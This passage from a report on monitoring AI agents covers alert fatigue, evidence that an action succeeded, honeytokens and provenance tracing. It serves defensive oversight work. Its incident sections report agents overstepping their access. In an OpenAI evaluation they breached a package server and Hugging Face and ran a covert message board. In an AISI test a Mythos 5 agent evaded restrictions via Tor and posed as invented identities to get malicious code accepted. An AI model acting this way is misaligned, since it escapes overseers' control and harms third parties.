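A miss rate like the one in the image experiment would greatly reduce the share of decisive actions found in a log review. The detector in the earlier example flagged 95 per cent of them. If a reviewer then dismissed 30 per cent of the true alerts, the detector and reviewer together would find only about 67 per cent of the decisive actions.

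In one experiment with security alerts, a higher rate of false alerts did not appear to make people less accurate. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, had 51 people each judge 50 alerts about logins from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time between logins. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86 per cent were false for the other. On average, 75 per cent of the first group and 76 per cent of the second judged a given alert correctly.

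But we can't tell from those averages whether the second group missed more attacks. Someone in that group who called every alert false would have been right 86 per cent of the time while missing every attack. The task was untimed, and the median participant finished it in under 16 minutes, which is hardly long enough to cause fatigue. True alerts also weren't very rare, at about one in seven.

The hospital and laboratory results carry over only partly to people reading agents' logs. A nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient, who isn't trying to fool the monitor. An analyst may need hours to check an alert, and may never learn that a dismissed one was true. In the image experiment, the tool was visible, but a decisive action in a log may be a routine request with a valid token, which a reader could examine closely and still not recognise. The experiments give good reason to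 expect more misses as attacks become rarer, but they don't establish a miss rate for log reviewers. The rarest targets in the experiments appeared 1 per cent of the time, about nine times the share of decisive actions in the earlier example.

### True alerts with innocent explanations

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99 per cent and added, "we still have to look at them." Yet survey respondents were almost evenly split on whether current intrusion detectors were inadequate.

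The interviews suggest why. Most of what analysts called false positives were *benign triggers*, alerts that work as designed but have a legitimate explanation within the organisation. One rule correctly reported outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly kept. Another looked for DROP TABLE, a command that deletes database tables, and fired whenever a furniture seller sold a drop-leaf table. The second example is closer to a plain false alarm, but the analyst had to know the customer's business to dismiss either alert.

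Yang and colleagues found that 49 per cent of alerts at their centre were benign triggers and at least 27 per cent came from real attacks that failed. A more accurate detector might still raise both kinds of alert, because both result from real activity. The analyst needs to know whether the activity was authorised and whether it worked.

Analysts often lack the context they need to judge an alert. One team that Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed investigated a large amount of unusual network traffic, then learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. Other teams worked for customers who wouldn't share network diagrams, or used commercial detectors whose vendors described each alert in one sentence and kept the reasoning secret. One interviewee said he couldn't respect an alert if the vendor wouldn't reveal its cause. Missing context can therefore cause the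 distrust that people usually blame on false alarms.

The study recruited its participants through contacts, and most worked in the security industry in Europe, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere. Self-reports are also limited evidence about judgement. According to a summary of *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), analysts were often right about true threats but struggled to support their answers with accurate evidence. Investigators should therefore be cautious about assuming that a note explaining why someone closed an alert gives the real reason.

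### OpenAI's three alerts

All three explanations could apply to what happened in the months around the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has published what triggered three alerts and how its staff responded.

| Alert (2026) | What set it off | What staff did | Closest cause of any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Port sweep inside the research environment | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop | Missing context |
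| 5 July | Trouble on the package server, which had failed under the agents' activity | Found an administrator-level compromise and took the server offline | Missing context about the wider campaign |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests linked to the package server | Investigated, stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face the next day | None |

A port sweep is a systematic check of which network services other machines offer. Responders read the alert of 27 June and investigated it, so it was neither lost among other alerts nor dismissed as false. They found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

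In a test of hacking ability, a port sweep could look like part of the work, much as outdated Java looks normal at a company that has chosen to keep it. Other facts suggested otherwise. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, although responders didn't find the evidence until 5 July. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access.

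Missing context is the explanation that fits best, but the record is too incomplete to confirm it. OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for the advice, the number of alerts the on-call staff were handling, or how often earlier port sweeps had proved harmless. A long run of harmless sweeps would suggest that the rarity of harmful ones had shaped the staff's judgement. Fatigue may have played no part. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it or how significant the agents' communication was. Part of the failure, then, was that information wasn't passed on.

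In response to the alert of 5 July, staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they had found. But they treated the incident largely as a compromise of one server. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

OpenAI's account of its response includes no alert between 5 and 19 July. As far as the record shows, the company failed to detect the intrusion while it was happening, rather than dismissing an alert about it.

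The alert of 19 July concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems that had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. It proved valuable because responders kept following the evidence and found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI's server name had also turned up in that investigation. The responders had context that nobody had in June, because Hugging Face had announced its break-in on 16 July.

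### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if it had, people can receive a warning, understand much of it and still let the run continue, as happened in June.

In June, a run continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it. OpenAI has since reversed that default for the most severe alerts, which now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

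The rule also pauses harmless work. Suppose one page in ten is true, and staff can clear six of the nine false ones in time. They will then pause four activities, one of them rightly. The rule is worth having if an attack that continues would do more than three times as much harm as a needless pause. If only one page in 100 were true, and staff still cleared two-thirds of the false ones, there would be 33 needless pauses for each justified one. OpenAI gives no figures for how many of its pages are false or how many its staff can clear in half an hour.

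The time limit also gives agents time to do harm. At the average pace of the July campaign, the agents would take about 80 recorded actions in 30 minutes. A 30-minute delay is still short compared with the nearly 13 hours they took to spread from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters.

The rule's effect will depend on what staff count as a false positive. The port sweep in June was real, so under a strict definition nobody could have cleared it and the run would have paused. But the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed also used "false positive" for real activity with an acceptable explanation. If OpenAI's staff do the same, they could clear the next port sweep by saying "it's only the evaluation". Pressure to keep an expensive experiment running would make them more likely to do so. A safer rule would require staff to show that the activity was both authorised and contained.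 Either rule would help only when an alert is severe enough to page someone, which a port sweep might not be.

### When the user is the overseer

Many coding agents ask their users for permission before taking certain actions. Each request works like an alert that stops the agent until somebody answers. A long task may produce many requests, nearly all of them harmless, and the user may not understand the command on the screen. The tendency to approve these requests with less and less thought is called *approval fatigue*.

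A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will still approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. A better test would plant dangerous requests among ordinary ones, as Sawyer and Hancock did with emails, and measure what share of the dangerous ones users approve as the task goes on.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was more than twice as common when people approved actions by hand as when a classifier decided. This is indirect evidence that people approve some harmful actions the classifier would have blocked. But the two groups may have given their agents different work, and a user who approves a harmful command may be tired or not know what it does. The comparison can't separate these causes, though it does count against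 treating human approval as the safer option by default.

### Grouping and ranking alerts

According to Ndichu and colleagues, a 2025 review of alert fatigue by Tariq and colleagues organises the research by whether tools replace analysts' work, support it, or share it with them. Grouping similar alerts mostly replaces it. In *Carbon Filter*, Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) group alerts by the command that started the program responsible. More than half of 102 million alerts fell into 1,638 groups. By learning what was normal within each group, their system filtered out 82 per cent of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1 per cent of malicious ones.

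Most of the team work for Broadcom, whose customers use the system, and the result depends on which attacks the company's experts had labelled. One customer had at least 38 million alerts a day, so removing 82 per cent would still leave nearly seven million. Grouping greatly shortens the queue, but people need a way to decide where to start.

Risk-based alerting, which practitioners have promoted since 2018, combines weak signals and shows an analyst a case only when the combined risk passes a threshold. A central system collects all the alerts and gives each a risk score, and further rules look for combinations on the same machine or account. A crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one machine in one day could indicate an infection.

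Uetz and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, turned this method into the ranking described in the previous section. They tested five hypotheses about what makes an alert more likely to be true, separately and together, on eight datasets. The table gives each hypothesis's average result with the best of the time spans they tried.

| An alert is more likely to be true if ... | Time span | Mean AUROC |
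|---|---|---|
| its rule has a high severity level | None | 0.72 |
| many alerts occur on the same machine or address (accumulation) | 1 minute | 0.81 |
| different rules fire on the same machine or address (variety) | 1 hour | 0.87 |
| its type of alert is rare (rarity) | 1 day | 0.48 |
| it doesn't recur at regular intervals (aperiodicity) | 1 day | 0.57 |
| All five, weighted using the other datasets | Mixed | 0.92 |

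AUROC here is the chance that a true alert ranks above a false one, so it determines how many false alerts a reviewer working down the queue reads before reaching a true one. In a queue with 1,000 false alerts, the average true alert would have 280 false ones above it at an AUROC of 0.72 and 80 at 0.92.

The gain was large on the dataset with the lowest share of true alerts, 44 among 9,186. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity alone. Ranking leaves analysts fewer alerts to read, but in that top tenth they would still meet about 20 false alerts for every true one.

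The best result also requires a delay, because the system scores an alert by accumulation or variety using what happened both before and after it. With a time span of an hour, that means waiting about half an hour. Using only earlier alerts reduced the mean AUROC to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. Uetz and colleagues call this loss manageable, but it removes most of the average advantage for an overseer who has to act at once. An investigator working after the event can still use the full method.

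Nobody has yet shown that the method reduces fatigue, because the evaluation involved no analysts. Uetz and colleagues note that people who distrust a ranking may still check the low-priority alerts. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The method did very well on the eighth, which came from a real company and included an attack the team had simulated. Other methods rank alerts by their causal history or have a language model assess them, but they usually need much more computation.

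The accumulation and variety of alerts help reveal a noisy campaign, but they don't identify its decisive action. Rarity was unreliable, though it might seem better suited to picking out a step that an agent took only once. Over a one-day span, rarity scored 0.99 on the dataset with the lowest share of true alerts and 0.40 on the one with the next lowest.

Yang and colleagues reconstructed a November 2021 intrusion in which an attacker entered a server through a misconfigured database at 03:42 and began downloading three files two minutes later. The network monitor raised 1,101 alerts, but none was for the database connection or the download. One was for scanning from the attacker's address, and the other 1,100 were for what the server did after it was captured, mostly attempts to log in to other machines. The number and variety of these alerts would both have pointed to the server, and the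 analysts blocked it the same day. But they had to investigate the server itself to find the download.

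## How can a log show that an action succeeded?

A log may give little sign that an action succeeded, as with the unreported download in 2021. Many logs record attempts in detail but outcomes only briefly, often as a single number. A web server may write almost the same line for a request that exploits a flaw as it would if it didn't have the flaw.

That number is usually a *return code*, which a program or service gives back when it finishes. By convention, a command returns zero for success and another number for an error, while a web service returns 200 for success and a number in the 400s or 500s for an error. The code describes how the program ended, which may have little to do with what the agent wanted. A command to delete a file if it exists can return zero when there is no such file. A website may respond to a wrong password with code 200 and a page explaining the mistake. The destructive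 commands in the July campaign were simulated, so they couldn't have destroyed anything, whatever codes they returned.

An error code can be just as misleading. A program that fails to connect to a database may print the whole address it tried, including the password. A service may also complete a request after the agent has stopped waiting and recorded a failure. An investigator who searched only for successful actions would skip both lines. (A plain refusal can also teach the agent something, even if it reveals no secret.)

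The twelve-line log avoids this problem because its results are correct by definition. A real log might show only a return code of zero for line 4, which wouldn't reveal that the configuration file contained the token T.

### Checking whether an attack could have worked

More than 20 years ago, researchers in intrusion detection took up the problem of *alert verification*, which means checking whether the attack behind an alert succeeded. Kruegel and Robertson, in *Alert Verification*, divide alerts into successful attacks, real attacks that failed, and harmless events that a detector mistook for attacks. One of their examples is Code Red, a worm that could infect only Microsoft's web server. An alert that Code Red is attacking a Linux machine is accurate, but nobody needs to act on it.

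*Using Alert Verification to Identify Successful Intrusion Attempts* (Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna, 2004) describes two ways to check whether the attack behind an alert succeeded. A passive check compares the alert with an inventory of machines and software that the defenders compiled earlier. It is quick and doesn't disturb the network, but the inventory may be out of date. An active check examines the target after the alert, either by testing it for the weakness the attack exploits or by logging in to look for traces of the attack. This gives current information, but the test can crash the service, and an attacker who already controls the machine may have removed the traces.

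One tool combined Snort, a network monitor, with Nessus, a program that tests machines for known weaknesses. On a small test network, it reduced 6,659 alerts to the 24 that were true positives. However, Nessus had also generated some of the attacks it was used to assess.

A second trial used two deliberately vulnerable machines on the open internet. In 14 days, Snort raised 243,613 alerts, and the tool marked 98.5 per cent of them as unsuccessful attacks. The researchers checked these by hand and found no mistakes. But most of the attacks targeted services that the machines didn't run, which is the easiest kind of failure to confirm. Kruegel and colleagues don't say how many of the other 3,662 alerts were successful attacks.

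Finding a weakness shows only that an attack could have worked. Scanning for weaknesses is also less useful when the agent has a valid credential. In the example, a scan would find nothing wrong, because the service is supposed to release D to anyone who presents T. The scan could help rule out attempts that rely on software flaws, but it couldn't confirm that line 10 succeeded.

When Kruegel announced the tool on a mailing list in 2003, Mike Stone replied, "I don't particularly care about attacks. I care about compromises." That is reasonable for someone with thousands of alerts to read. But failed attempts still help to reveal a campaign, so labeling them and giving them a lower priority is safer than deleting them.

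Language models can now do some of this checking. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents a test in which a model starts from one alert and searches a live system of stored logs for evidence before deciding whether to pass the alert on. However, the model can dismiss real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of 59 alerts that showed it an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the earlier stage had detected, 12 to 17 disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue. A rule that let the model close an alert only when it was highly confident and rated the risk below a set limit recovered six of the 17, but added 4.6 false alerts a day.

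### Matching a request with its reply

A monitor can also check how the target responded. Sommer and Paxson added this ability to the network monitor Bro, now called Zeek, in *Enhancing Byte-Level Network Intrusion Detection Signatures with Context* (2003). Their rules could match a request together with its reply, so a suspicious web request did not have to raise an alert if the server answered with an error. But such a rule depends on the server's return code, which can mislead in the ways described above.

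*ATLANTIDES* (Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle, 2007) describes a system that examines the content of a server's reply instead. The system learned what the server's normal output looked like and kept an alert only if the output that followed was unusual. It would keep an alert if a web page suddenly contained a table of passwords, even with a return code of 200. In one test on web traffic, false alerts fell from 1,683 to 774 and the system still detected every attack. In seven of eight tests, false alerts fell by 50 to 100 per cent.

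The system also treats a missing reply as a possible success. An attack that takes over or crashes a server often produces no reply, so the system keeps the alert if none arrives within 60 seconds. An ordinary fault can also prevent a reply, but the analyst would have received that alert even without the extra check.

This approach works poorly when a successful attack produces a normal reply. Line 10 would probably go unnoticed, because a service that regularly releases D to token holders would be sending its usual output. A network monitor also can't read encrypted replies without the keys. Sommer (2005), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed having the web server report each request and reply to the monitor, which covers encrypted sessions too. But the evidence then comes from the machine under attack, and an intruder who takes over that machine may be able to falsify it.

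### Separate labels for attempts and successes

Some recent systems record an attack's outcome as well as its type. *SECTRACER* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses separate labels for attempted, blocked and "exploitable" attacks. The system also copies each monitored packet, a small unit of network traffic, at the first and last network switch on its route. If only the first copy appears, the packet never reached its target.

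An attack's arrival at its target is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the attack worked. Even the label "exploitable" depends on the priority Snort assigns to that type of alert, not on anything observed on the target. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the label isn't definitive evidence of a full compromise. They tested the system on two simulated intrusions, so its accuracy on a working company's network is unknown.

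Evaluations of AI agents also need to distinguish calling a tool from completing an attack. *AGATE* (2026) reports that 40 of 47 harmful instructions led an agent to call a tool, but cautions that this "measures invocation, not successful host compromise". The figure is therefore not the rate of successful attacks.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to judge whether an attempt succeeded than whether one was made. They had three language models read the records of coding agents and vote on whether each agent had tried to obtain a hidden solution and whether the attempt had helped. Human readers checked 400 runs and agreed with the models about attempts in 87.8 per cent of them and about successes in 82.3 per cent.

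The models and the humans disagreed much more about which runs had succeeded when the agents had no internet access. In 100 such runs, the models found 30 successes and the humans found 24, but they agreed on only 12. With internet access, agreement on success was 93 per cent.

The likely reason is the kind of evidence available. An agent that downloads a solution leaves a request and a file in the log. Without internet access, nearly all the successes the models flagged involved code that seemed to come from the agent's training, so a reader had to infer success from the agent's reasoning and finished program. Attempts alone were a poor guide to success. In some tests, agents searched the project's local history for later versions in up to 61 per cent of runs, but the models never classified such a search as successful, because the researchers had removed those versions.

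### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that an action succeeded can come from the reply, a change on the target, the agent's later use of something it gained, or data leaving the system. For an attack meant to steal data, these are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The table applies each kind of evidence to the twelve-line log.

| Evidence | In the example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
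| Reply | The service answers line 10 with a file and refuses lines 5–9 | Whether the file is really D, and complete |
| Change of state | The archive from line 11 is on the disk and contains D | Whether the archive went anywhere |
| Later use | Line 10 presents T, which first appeared in the result of line 4 | Whether the agent also had T from another source |
| Data leaving | The network's own records show an upload the size of the archive at line 12 | Whether anyone opened it |

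A reply from the target is the easiest evidence to collect, but it only shows how the target responded at that moment. A change of state is better evidence because someone else can check it afterwards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test for agents that cheat on tasks, records each command's return code and hashes of protected files, which are short fingerprints calculated from the files' contents. If a command to alter a file returns zero, the code for success, but the file's hash stays the same, the command didn't change the file. If the command returns an error but the hash is different, the command may have done part of its work before failing.

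Overseers can see a change of state only if something records it. In *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025) pair each step of an attack with its effect on the system and the records needed to see that effect. They found that the two monitoring tools researchers use most often don't adequately cover changes to environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start and that attackers often exploit. *Beyond Collection* (2026) points out that Zeek, which monitors only the network, can't see a program starting on a machine. A language model helping with that study wrongly rated Zeek's coverage of one technique that involves starting a program as complete, and a person corrected it. The absence of a trace is therefore evidence of failure only if the log would have recorded a success.

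Some successful actions change nothing on the target. Reading T at line 4 leaves the configuration file unchanged, so a hash can't reveal the theft. The best evidence that line 4 succeeded is at line 10, where the service accepts T. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) relies on the same inference in its study of a game where players try to hijack one another's defences with written instructions. It treats an attack containing the target's own access code as a sign that somebody had already extracted the code.

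Later use of a token can confirm that it was stolen, but a theft may have happened even if the log shows no later use, since an agent may keep a stolen token for days or pass it to another agent. If the log ended at line 9, it would show no use of T, but T would still be exposed, so the overseer should cancel it anyway.

Data leaving the system is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence here because the upload is the harm itself, and equipment outside the agent's control can record it. But encryption may hide what left, and a small secret can leave without a noticeable rise in traffic, as T would if it were sent inside an ordinary web request. The ranking would be different for an attack meant to destroy data, because the damage is a change to the system's state and no data needs to leave.

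### Planted credentials and files

Overseers can also plant a credential that opens nothing, or a file that nobody needs, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. Security staff often call these *honeytokens*. Since no legitimate task requires one, its use is a strong sign that someone is looking for things to steal.

Alerts on the use of a planted credential have high precision because harmless work almost never triggers them. Suppose a company has 10,000 harmless runs, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of using the credential, and one harmful run with a 20 per cent chance. The company can expect 0.1 false alerts and 0.2 true ones, so an alert would be right about two-thirds of the time. A detector with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would raise about 100 false alerts on the same runs, and under 1 per cent of its alerts would be right. But there is an 80 per cent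 chance that the harmful run would not use the planted credential and so would raise no alert.

The false-positive rate isn't quite zero in practice. A backup program may open a planted file, and a security tool that tests leaked credentials may try a planted one. A decoy also gives more useful alerts in a place that only an intruder or a misbehaving agent is likely to reach. The two vulnerable machines that Kruegel and colleagues put on the internet were decoys of a kind, and they drew about 17,400 alerts a day, nearly all for attacks that failed.

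In the twelve-line log, a planted secrets file would raise an alert at line 2, when the agent tried to open it. That would reveal the campaign before any harm, though line 2 isn't on the successful path. A false token placed beside T in the configuration file might catch the agent between lines 4 and 10, but only if the agent tried it before T. A decoy in a directory the agent never visited wouldn't raise an alert.

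In the July intrusion, an agent checked 14 exposed credentials against Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, at least 16 hours before any agent ran a command on a Hugging Face machine. A planted credential among them could have given the company an early warning, but somebody would have had to plant it in the public dataset that the agent happened to search.

Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) tests an attacking agent on a network that includes decoy machines, and an attempt can end with the agent abandoning a decoy. A decoy machine can still record the visit before the agent leaves. But if an agent recognises a planted credential and never uses it, the overseer may get no alert.

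### The AI Security Institute's Tor alert

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

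The test consisted of 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed every run using automated transcript scanning and expert reading. They found 19 actions outside the test's permitted scope, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

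Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The agent invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve its code, and sent people messages and files intended to get them to run malicious code.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so an outside connection was normal. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert. Staff found it through AISI's general security monitoring, which detected an effect at the boundary of the system.

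Detecting this depended partly on luck. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without those restrictions, it might have sent the same code over an ordinary permitted connection, which wouldn't have raised this alert. AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

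The four kinds of evidence support different conclusions about whether the agent succeeded. GitHub's reply indicated success, because it accepted the proposed change for review. The project's code did not change, because a human maintainer refused to add the malicious code. There was also evidence of later use, because later agents found and used accounts, files and instructions that one agent had left on GitHub. The Tor traffic showed that data had left, but staff had to read the transcript to learn what the agent was doing.

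AISI also needed evidence from outside the logs. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and contacted other affected people and organisations. A member of the public had opened some of the suspicious code, but in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### When only part of the attack works

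A label of success or failure doesn't show how close an attack came to succeeding. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), professional testers counted the accounts that an AI attacker had compromised separately from "almost-there" attacks, which failed because of trivial mistakes. An agent that can try thousands of times may soon correct such a mistake, so a near-success deserves more urgent attention than a request that could not have worked.

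Partial success also changes what the overseer has to do. If the agent in the example had stopped after line 4, no data would have left, but somebody would need to replace T. If it had stopped after line 11, the overseer would also need to delete the archive and check for other copies of D. A useful record would give the furthest stage that the evidence confirms and mark later stages as unknown, not failed. Kruegel and colleagues' tool had a third label, "undetermined", for alerts it couldn't check.

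The hardest cases are those in which every step succeeds and looks harmless on its own. In lines 4, 10, 11 and 12, the agent read a configuration file, fetched dataset D with a valid token, packed it into an archive and uploaded it, as a nightly backup might. But the agent had no permission to take D, and it sent the archive to an outside address. In the AISI incident, opening an account, proposing a change and commenting on it were also ordinary uses of GitHub. The comments became suspicious once a reader knew that the same agent controlled several of the accounts.

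Checking each action separately won't reveal such an attack, no matter how good the evidence is that each one worked. The upload at line 12 is the easiest step to recognise as harmful, because it breaks a rule about where D may go. An investigator who has confirmed the upload can trace back from it to the step that read the configuration file, which would probably never have raised an alert.

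## How does a provenance graph lead from a result back to its causes?

To trace a confirmed upload back to its causes, an investigator needs a record of what affected what, such as a *provenance graph*. This graph is usually built from the operating system's log. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each edge is an event that links two nodes, and it points in the direction information moved. When a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process. When a process writes to a file, the edge runs from the process to the file. When one process starts another, the edge runs from the first to the second.

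Each edge also has a time, because influence runs only forward. Whatever someone writes to a file at 10:05 can't affect a process that finished reading it at 10:00. It is easy to miss this in a plain graph and follow a path that goes back in time. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VCAUSE*, avoid the problem with a *versioned* graph, which gains a new node whenever a file or process changes. In the twelve-line log, the archive before line 11 and the archive after it would be two nodes. One edge would run from the old version to the new one, and another from the program that wrote it. Every path then runs forward in time, and an investigator can ask about the archive as it stood at a particular moment. (The main purpose of their system is to let an investigator check that nobody has altered the graph.)

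### Tracing backwards and forwards

*Backward tracing* means following the graph from a known result to the earlier events that could have caused it. King and Chen, in *Backtracking Intrusions*, describe BackTracker, a program from 2003 that introduced the method for investigating break-ins. An administrator gives it a detection point, such as a file that shouldn't exist, and it reads the log from the end to the beginning:

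1. Put the detection point in an empty graph. Give it a time limit, which is the earliest time at which the administrator knows something was wrong with it.
2. Take the latest event in the log that the program hasn't examined yet.
3. Check whether the event affected an item already in the graph, and did so before that item's time limit. If not, skip the event.
4. If so, draw an edge from the event's source to the item it affected. If the source is new to the graph, add it, and use the time of this event as its time limit.
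5. Go back to step 2 until no events are left.

The time limits exclude events that happened too late to matter. The program needs only one pass through the log because it reaches the latest relevant event first, so the first time limit it sets for an item is the right one.

Many events last for a while, which complicates the time condition. Fang, Gao and colleagues give a general form of it in *Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation*. Suppose one event carries information from A to B and another carries information from B to C. The second depends on the first if the first started before the second ended. For example, if a browser downloads data from 10:00 to 10:05 and writes to a file from 10:03 to 10:04, some of the download could be in the file.

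Forward tracing instead starts from a known cause, reads the log from that moment on, and adds everything that the items in the graph later affect. An investigator who has traced an upload back to a stolen token can trace forward from the token to look for other programs that used it. Forward traces often grow faster than backward ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards a Timely Causality Analysis for Enterprise Security* that a process has only one parent but may have many children.

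Both kinds of trace can cross from one machine to another. Liu and colleagues' system matches a connection on the first machine to one on the second that has the two addresses swapped and roughly the same time. This requires logs from both machines, which an investigator may not have if the machines belong to different owners, as many did in July.

### Tracing the upload in the twelve-line log

The twelve-line log produces very different traces depending on how it records the agent's work. In the first case, each line and each network connection has its own node. The log also records two links between lines. Line 10 used the token T that line 4 revealed, and line 11 used the dataset D that line 10 obtained.

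The investigator starts from the connection to the outside address. Line 12 sent the archive there, and line 11 wrote the archive using D from line 10. Line 10 received D over its own connection to the service, using T from line 4. Line 4 read the configuration file. Nothing in the log wrote to that file, so the trace ends there. It contains lines 4, 10, 11 and 12. Lines 1–3 and the refused requests on lines 5–9 are excluded because nothing they returned went into any item in the graph.

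The trace excludes the five refused requests because each connection has its own node. If the log had a single node for the whole service, those requests would count as earlier influences on the service, and the trace would include them.

Now suppose that the operating system recorded only one agent process, which ran from line 1 to line 12. Before sending out the archive, that process listed a directory, failed to open a secrets file, guessed a password, read the configuration file and received five refusals. All of these events affected the process before the upload, so they satisfy the time condition, and the trace contains all twelve lines. A tracing program could leave out the secrets file because the read failed, but it couldn't leave out the refusals so easily, because the operating system treats them as network messages that arrived successfully.

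| What the log records | Lines in the trace | Decisive lines found | Other lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines, with the links for T and D | 4, 10, 11, 12 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| One agent process | 1–12 | 4 of 4 | 8 |
| Separate lines, without the links | 11, 12 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

The one-process trace is a small case of *dependence explosion*, in which a trace grows to thousands of events because a long-running process appears to depend on everything it has read. Versioned nodes don't prevent this, because each version of the process follows from the previous one. The version that uploaded the archive still descends from the versions that received the refusals. The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. If the log separates the lines but doesn't record the links between them, the trace stops at line 11 and never reaches the stolen token.

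Lee, Zhang and Xu describe a realistic case in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. A user kept a browser and an email program open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, one of which contained a malicious link. The user clicked the link, and the browser downloaded a harmful program. A backward trace from that program led to the browser and then to 225 connections, any of which could have been the source. Timing didn't identify the right one, because the browser queued file writes and carried them out later. The connection closest in time to the write was a harmless one to Google.

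The same thing can happen in a forward trace. In another of their tests, an employee opened three secret files in a text editor, copied from one into a web page, and downloaded the page from home. The ordinary log showed one editor process that had read all three files and a web server that then answered 38 connections. An investigator could conclude only that any of the secrets might have gone to any of the connections.

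### Splitting a process into units of work

King and Chen first dealt with the problem by letting BackTracker hide files that nobody changed during the period, small helper programs, and a few files that almost every login session reads and writes, such as the history of typed commands. In one real intrusion, this reduced the trace from 9,825 events to 28. But this filtering assumes that the attacker didn't use the hidden files. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately pass information through a file that investigators usually ignore.

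Their own system, BEEP, records activity in finer detail instead. Most long-running programs spend their time in a loop that waits for a request and then handles it. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate *unit* and assumes that an output depends only on earlier inputs in the same unit. It also records certain links between units, such as when one part of a browser queues a file write and another part carries it out. In the browser case, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23, and the graph led back to the right email.

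The units need to match how the program works. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found such a loop in all of them. BEEP finds the loops and the links through training, which means monitoring each program as it performs typical tasks. It then modifies the program to record those loops and links. If a newly installed program hasn't been prepared this way, BEEP has to treat the whole process as one unit again. *MPI* argues that it is very hard to make this training correct and complete. In its rival method, people mark the high-level tasks in a program, which requires no training but does require someone who understands the program.

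A missed link could be worse than an unsplit process, as the last row of the table shows. An unsplit process gives an investigator too much to read, but it still includes the cause. An agent is a harder case than a web server because its model receives earlier results again at each step, so successive passes through its loop aren't independent.

Finer records can also take up a lot of space. *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) reduces the space needed by attaching labels to units. A unit that receives data from two connections gets a label for each. If it then writes to a file, the system logs the write with both labels, and any unit that reads the file inherits them. The system logs only lasting changes and outgoing messages, and it produced about 13 megabytes of logs a day in the paper's tests.

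A log that records a read only when it leads to a write or message suits an investigator who wants to know where a file came from. It is less suitable for noticing a campaign of repeated attempts, because an agent could try to open hundreds of protected files, fail every time, and leave little trace.

### Following the rarest edges first

Other remedies use the ordinary log and estimate which edges matter. Liu and colleagues' PrioTracker changes the order of the search by always taking the highest-priority event from a queue. It adds that event to the graph and puts the events connected to it in the queue. It stops when the queue is empty or time runs out.

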